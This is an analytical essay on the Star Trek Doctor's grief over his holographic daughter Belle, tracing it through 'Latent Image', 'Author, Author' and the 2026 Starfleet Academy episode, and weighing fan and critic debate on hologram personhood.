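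When the Doctor finds out, Janeway plans to do it again. She compares him to a replicator, the machine that makes the crew's food, which they repair when it breaks. Seven of Nine, who is part machine herself, challenges her. The crew freed Seven from the Borg, a collective of similar beings, and she has been learning from Janeway how to be an individual. Seven says she may have picked the wrong teacher. Janeway relents and tells the Doctor everything. He breaks down again, and this time the crew take turns sitting with him. After two weeks he is still struggling, but he notices that Janeway is ill and sends her to bed.

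The dates are hard to reconcile with the view that Belle's death taught the Doctor to bear loss. Memory Alpha gives the captain's log in "Real Life" as stardate 50836.2, and Jetal died on stardate 50979. A thousand units make roughly a year in this period of *Star Trek*. Taken at face value, the dates mean that he lost Jetal, a patient, about seven weeks after his daughter, and fell apart over it. The show's writers probably didn't intend the connection in 1999, and nobody in "Latent Image" mentions Belle.

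This may be because the Doctor had no treatment that could save Belle, but could have saved Jetal and chose not to. He felt as much guilt as grief over Jetal, and nothing he learned at Belle's bedside would have taught him how to live with that choice.

"Latent Image" supports Paris's claim that the Doctor would be stuck if he avoided his loss. Janeway gave him the escape that Paris had talked him out of, and a year and a half later his crisis resumed where it had stopped. The episode gives much less support to the idea that loss itself makes him grow, since Jetal's death nearly destroyed him. If he grows at all, it is because he keeps the memory and has friends with him while he works through it.

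Janeway's treatment of the Doctor also shows that his standing was still insecure. When his program began to fail in "The Swarm", Kes refused to let the others reset him. Ex Astris Scientia's *Star Trek Voyager (VOY) Season 3 Reviews* suggests that the decision not to reset him may mark the line between a tool and a sentient being, but within a year Janeway was again treating him as a tool.

### "Author, Author" (2001)

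By the last season the Doctor had more of a place among the crew. At the end of "Lineage", Torres asks him to be godfather to her baby and he happily accepts, though neither mentions the family she once rewrote for him. According to A Slice of Shelf, the Doctor was still developing in "Real Life", so the episode doesn't dig deeply, and he really questioned his existence and position only in the final season.

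In "Author, Author", first shown on 18 April 2001, a legal hearing considers that question. The Doctor has written an interactive holodeck novel, *Photons, Be Free*. Jammer's Reviews, which calls this one of *Voyager*'s most entertaining episodes, describes the novel's hero as a medical hologram whose crew treat him only as a piece of technology. The resemblance hurts the real crew, and the Doctor decides to revise the novel. His publisher distributes the unrevised version anyway and argues that a hologram has no rights over it.

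Tuvok, the ship's security chief, tries to win by showing that the Doctor is an artist, without settling whether he is a person. *I Like My Coffee Black and My Crew Lost* (2011) contrasts this with a similar *Next Generation* story about Data, which depended on whether he was a life form. But the law in the Doctor's case defines an artist as a person who creates an original work, so Janeway and the others have to argue that he is a person after all. They testify to how far he has outgrown his program.

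The arbiter's ruling is narrow:

- He extends the legal definition of "artist" to include the Doctor, gives him the right to control his work, and orders the recall of every copy of the novel.
- He declines to rule that the Doctor is a person under the law. He lists traits that people associate with persons, such as creativity and fallibility, and says he doesn't know whether the Doctor has them or merely simulates them. He expects that somebody will eventually have to decide.

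The ruling lets the Doctor stop a publisher from selling his book, but it doesn't settle whether he may resign from Starfleet or refuse to have his memory erased, as Janeway had erased it before. It also doesn't cover any other hologram.

The hearing adds almost no support to the claim that he grows through loss, because nobody offers his mourning for Belle or his breakdown over Jetal as evidence that he is a person. Such evidence might not have helped, since an arbiter who can't tell real creativity from simulated creativity would have the same trouble with grief. He wrote *Photons, Be Free*, the book that brought him to court, out of resentment at how people treat holograms, and writing it earned him what standing he has. In the last scene, set four months later, holograms of the Doctor's model, with his face, are working in a mine, and one of them recommends the book to another.

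## The 2026 sequel and the dispute over whether Belle was a person

*Star Trek* returned to Belle's death on 26 February 2026, in "The Life of the Stars", the eighth episode of *Star Trek: Starfleet Academy*. The series follows a class of cadets in the 32nd century, just over 800 years after *Voyager*. Picardo again plays the Doctor, who now teaches at the Academy and has outlived everyone he knew on the ship.

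### A second daughter

One of the cadets is also a hologram, or "photonic", as later *Star Trek* series call such beings. Her name is SAM, short for Series Acclimation Mil, and she comes from Kasq, a planet of light-based people who evolved out of holograms, according to SlashFilm. They sent her to the Academy as their emissary to organic beings. Kerrice Brooks, who plays her, told a convention audience that SAM feels a certain age but is only weeks old, "like a newborn", Popverse reported. SAM wants the Doctor as her mentor from the day they meet, but he keeps brushing her off.

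By the eighth episode SAM is failing. Attackers shot her during a training exercise, the repairs haven't held, and she collapses in a theatre class. The Doctor takes her to Kasq with the Academy's chancellor, Nahla Ake, whose species lives almost for ever. On the way SAM tells him that she is afraid of dying and would like to fall in love first. When her makers examine her, the Doctor refuses to hold her hand. Keith DeCandido writes in Reactor's *Theatre Kids* (2026) that his refusal seems unimaginably cruel until viewers learn the reason.

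After the makers have given up on SAM and shut her down, the Doctor tells her, now that she can't hear him, that she reminded him of Belle and that he kept away from her because of it. He has lost everyone else he loved since Belle, and he calls himself a coward. He says he can "bear my infinity" only because he doesn't have to love anyone.

SAM's trouble began before the shooting, when her makers created her as a seventeen-year-old. She never had the childhood in which other people gradually learn to cope with distress, so her first serious trauma overloaded her. The remedy is to recreate her as a baby and let her grow up, with her earlier memories added to the new ones. Reviewers disagree about whether the Doctor or Ake thinks of this. She needs a parent, and after some hesitation the Doctor agrees to raise her for seventeen years.

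He can do this because time runs faster on Kasq. In the dialogue, five years there equal three days on Earth, so seventeen years take about ten days. Ake later says two weeks, which leaves some time for the journey. SlashFilm's article says only "moments" pass elsewhere, but that is too short, because the cadets are rehearsing a play in the meantime. Ake hints in her log that she stayed for all seventeen years.

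### How the writers came back to Belle

Gaia Violo, who created the series and wrote the episode with Jane Maggs, told TV Insider that the Doctor's refusal to be a mentor "was there from the very beginning". The writers found the story behind it later, while working out how the cadets should deal with a classmate's death, and the link to "Real Life" was then "a no-brainer". So they probably used Belle to explain a coldness they had already given him.

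The showrunner, Noga Landau, had a more practical reason. She and her colleagues were children when Picardo was on *Voyager*, and they felt that an actor who gives up years of his life to return to a role should get a good story. She told Ryan Britt, for *Why Star Trek Just Returned To An Underrated Tear-Jerker Episode From 1997*, that they asked Picardo, "what if you became a father, but for real this time?"

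Most reviewers were delighted. FictionMachine (2026) thought the episode might be among the best in the franchise's sixty years and admired its treatment of someone who lives for centuries with memories that can't fade. DeCandido, long frustrated by shows that let characters forget their traumas within a week, praised this one for dealing with them. Tell-Tale TV's *Star Trek* reviewer cried at the Doctor's confession and liked the use of the cadets' play, Thornton Wilder's *Our Town*. The play's Stage Manager is a character in the story but also stands outside it, and Ake challenges the Doctor to stop being the Stage Manager and live again.

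Ex Astris Scientia's review gave the episode two points out of ten, describing it as an hour of almost uninterrupted talk about feelings, in which the Doctor has been pitying himself for centuries and Belle is "nostalgia bait". The review also reasonably asks why a girl he knew so briefly should matter more than the whole crew of Voyager, who were a family to him for seven years and whom he also lost. SlashFilm's article calls Belle his first major loss, which is true if Freya doesn't count. A commenter under DeCandido's review suggested that the script had no time to cover eight centuries of bereavement and used "Real Life" to represent all of it. This is quite plausible, and would partly explain the Doctor's fixation on Belle.

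### What happens to the lesson of 1997

Landau summarised "Real Life" for Britt as a story in which the Doctor loses his daughter, "basically shuts the whole thing down" and says he is never doing that again. In the 1997 episode, he shut the program down before Belle died, but Paris talked him into going back, and he stayed until her death. The Geekiary's *Star Trek* review gets this right. The 2026 script apparently does too, since DeCandido reports that the Doctor explains he had to watch his daughter die.

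The difference matters because Paris had warned the Doctor that he would always be stuck if he turned his back on Belle. The Doctor took Paris's advice, yet he is stuck 800 years later. If he had run away for good, the sequel would instead prove Paris right, and SAM would be his chance to do what he had failed to do.

Landau's remark has a kinder reading. She mentions the death before the shutdown, so she may mean that the Doctor ended the program after Belle died. *Voyager* never showed that, though it would explain why nobody mentioned the family again. In that case he would have followed only half of Paris's advice, saying goodbye to his daughter but not staying to support his wife and son, and he would have had to grieve alone. Paris's argument holds up much better on this reading.

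The two episodes also treat suffering differently. In "Real Life", the Doctor learns what a family is by going through a terrible loss, whereas in the 2026 episode such a loss breaks anyone who hasn't been prepared by years of smaller hurts with a parent nearby. SAM's diagnosis fits the Doctor well, since Starfleet activated him as an adult with no childhood, and Belle died only about two years later. His breakdown over Ahni Jetal in "Latent Image" looks rather like SAM's collapse. If the 2026 theory is right, Torres and Paris tried to teach him about bereavement when he lacked the means to absorb it. The parallel is limited, though, because SAM broke down within 209 days and the Doctor has kept working for eight centuries.

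In *Voyager*, the Doctor kept getting attached to people after Belle died. Within months he was teaching Seven of Nine how to be human, and he later fell in love with her. In "Blink of an Eye" (2000), he spends three years on another world where time runs fast and, as DeCandido mentions, has a family there. If he ever vowed to give up family life, he broke the vow within three years. He must therefore have withdrawn later, after many more deaths, rather than as soon as Belle died.

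The novelist Christopher L. Bennett suggested something similar in the comments under DeCandido's review. He proposed that each later loss may have reminded the Doctor of the first, until Belle stood for all of them. Bennett thinks this would require the Doctor's memories to be as changeable as a human's, and CinemaBlend treats them as perfect. But the meaning of a memory can change even if the memory stays exact. The Doctor could also presumably have had his memory of Belle removed, as Janeway once removed his memories of Jetal, but he has kept it.

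The Doctor needs less courage to love SAM than it first appears. He avoids love because the people he loves die and he doesn't, but SAM is also a hologram and presumably the one cadet who could live as long as he does. Still, he has just seen her makers switch her off, and Ready Steady Cut's *Star Trek* recap reasonably argues that he is terrified of raising her because he might lose a second daughter.

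### Whether the Doctor's grief is real

Bennett liked the episode but was bothered that the Doctor was still "so hung up on Belle". He argued that the family were never sentient, "just NPCs convincingly programmed to mimic human behavior". (An NPC is a character in a game that no player controls.) He would have expected the Doctor to outgrow this "training-wheels relationship" and look for connections with real people.

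Another commenter, Eduardo Jencarelli, replied that the Doctor had formed a real attachment even if the family wasn't real. He compared it with a *Next Generation* story in which the first officer, Riker, falls for a holodeck woman, Minuet, although he knows she is a program. Bennett answered that people often form strong attachments to fictional characters, and that this isn't the same as loving a real person. He thought the Doctor knew the difference, because when Belle was dying, the Doctor first chose to switch off the simulation. Paris then persuaded him to face the end of the story, much as somebody might finish a novel that makes them cry.

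The two disagree less than it seems. Neither denies that the Doctor felt something, and grief only requires a mind in the person who grieves. Someone deceived into mourning a friend who never existed is mistaken about the friend but still in pain. So if the Doctor is sentient, his grief can be real even if Belle felt nothing, though how strong it was remains an open question.

The comparison with a novel is inadequate because Belle answered her father, which no character in a novel can do for a reader. At the family meeting, she was reacting to something he had just done. His attempt to escape doesn't prove much, since human parents sometimes flee a hospital too.

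Bennett has a point about what the Doctor said at the time. The Doctor talked about his own pain and never asked what switching off the program would do to Belle. A father who thought his daughter was conscious would surely have wondered. This suggests that in 1997 the Doctor hadn't decided what she was, even though he loved her.

### Whether Belle could be harmed

The Doctor's beliefs about Belle are poor evidence of what she was. Janeway believed for years that he was closer to a replicator than to a person, and the series plainly presents that belief as mistaken. Belle could have been harmed only if she was sentient, and whether she was sentient did not depend on her father's state of mind.

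The obvious argument against her is that she was a program, running on a ship's computer and projected in light. But so is the Doctor, and so is SAM. Anyone who thinks that they count and Belle doesn't needs some other difference, and several of the candidates fail:

- **Purpose.** Belle existed to teach the Doctor about families. Starfleet built him to fill in for an absent physician, and SAM's makers built her to report on organic life.
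- **Age.** The Doctor had been running for more than two years when Belle died, while she had existed for a matter of days or weeks. But SAM was only weeks old when she enrolled, and nobody at the Academy thinks that a reason to switch her off.
- **Behaviour.** Belle is frightened, forgives people and changes her mind for a reason. On this evidence she does at least as well as the Doctor did in his first weeks.
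- **Recognition.** The crew came to treat the Doctor as one of them, and a whole planet vouches for SAM. Only her father ever spoke up for Belle. That explains how people treated her, but the Doctor didn't start to feel on the day his captain admitted that he could.

Their inner workings are a better basis for distinguishing the Doctor from Belle. The Doctor has his own program, which learns, breaks down and keeps its memories when he moves from one room to another. A holodeck character may be more like a part in a play, with the ship's computer as the actor. The computer could then produce Belle's cries without anyone being afraid, just as an actor can perform a death without dying. If the holodeck works this way, Bennett is right and the Doctor is in a different class from his daughter.

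*Star Trek* has never established that it does, and Moriarty is a problem for the theory because he began as a fictional role and became conscious. Bennett is probably right about what the writers assumed in 1997. Landau seems to assume the same, since being a father "for real this time" implies that the last time wasn't real. Neither episode confirms it, though, and a cautious person in the Doctor's position would have had some reason to worry.

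### Whether Torres could rewrite the family

Commenter C.T. Phipps joked that the sequel had made official an old SF Debris gag in which Torres traumatises the Doctor by killing his child. Ex Astris Scientia's review has a similar line, "Damn you, B'Elanna Torres!" Bennett called the charge absurd, writing that Torres only made the program more random and realistic and that the Doctor chose to see it through.

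If the family felt nothing, that is nearly a full defence, because the Doctor agreed to the changes and only he could be hurt by them. One might still complain that a friend who helps someone experiment on himself ought to mention the worst that could happen.

If the family were sentient, the Doctor's consent to Torres's changes wasn't enough. In that case, she froze three people in the middle of dinner, replaced their temperaments without asking them and exposed a child to fatal accidents so that her father could learn something. The Doctor had already done worse by creating a wife and children who had to adore him. Brooks told Inverse that she prepared for SAM partly by drawing on *Voyager*'s stories about hologram rights, "the right to feel, the right to exist". A sentient Belle would have had a claim to both rights, but her father could have ended her existence with a spoken command.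 Pausing her would have been less serious if he came back, because she wouldn't have noticed.

SAM's case suggests that much of this depends on the reason for the change. Her makers and the Doctor rewrite her far more drastically than Torres rewrote anyone, and they don't ask her either, because she is already shut down. But she had told the Doctor that she was afraid to die, so their position is roughly that of surgeons operating on an unconscious patient. Torres, by contrast, made her changes for the Doctor's benefit, not Belle's.

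Even with a good reason, it isn't clear that SAM survives. She returns with two sets of memories, one from seventeen years of childhood and one from her time as a cadet. Violo described the episode to Britt as a goodbye to the first version of SAM, and told TV Insider that the new one begins the next episode not knowing who she is. If the first SAM is gone, the Doctor has lost her as well as Belle, and the new SAM he is raising is a third girl.

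Another commenter under DeCandido's review wondered whether SAM had holographic children to play with on Kasq. The episode doesn't show any. If the Doctor did order playmates for her, he would again have had to decide whether holographic children were people, and also what to do with them when she left for the Academy.

### The father and daughter since February 2026

In the next episode, "300th Night", SAM draws on her new childhood when she suggests that a fellow cadet, Caleb, try something from his own, which leads him to the password for his missing mother's messages. By then, the Doctor has been SAM's father for seventeen years. On her first adventure since coming home, she joins Caleb's unauthorised trip to find his mother. The planet's new rulers arrest SAM and threaten to execute her as a spy before Ake's ship gets the cadets out.

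Violo promised Britt that viewers would see more of the relationship. As a hint about the second season, Landau told TV Insider that Picardo had become "the baby whisperer" on the set and kept having to act with babies. Sci-Fi Bulletin's *Starfleet Academy ends with season 2* (2026) reported on 23 March that the second season, which had already finished filming, would be the last. It will start in March 2027, according to Griffin's *Divisive Star Trek spin-off confirms role for British film legend* (2026).

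Picardo was on the panel that presented the new season in New York in October. The synopsis in Paramount+'s *"Star Trek" Beams Into the Big Apple* (2026) does not mention the Doctor or SAM, but it describes a mysterious new cadet "whose existence raises questions".
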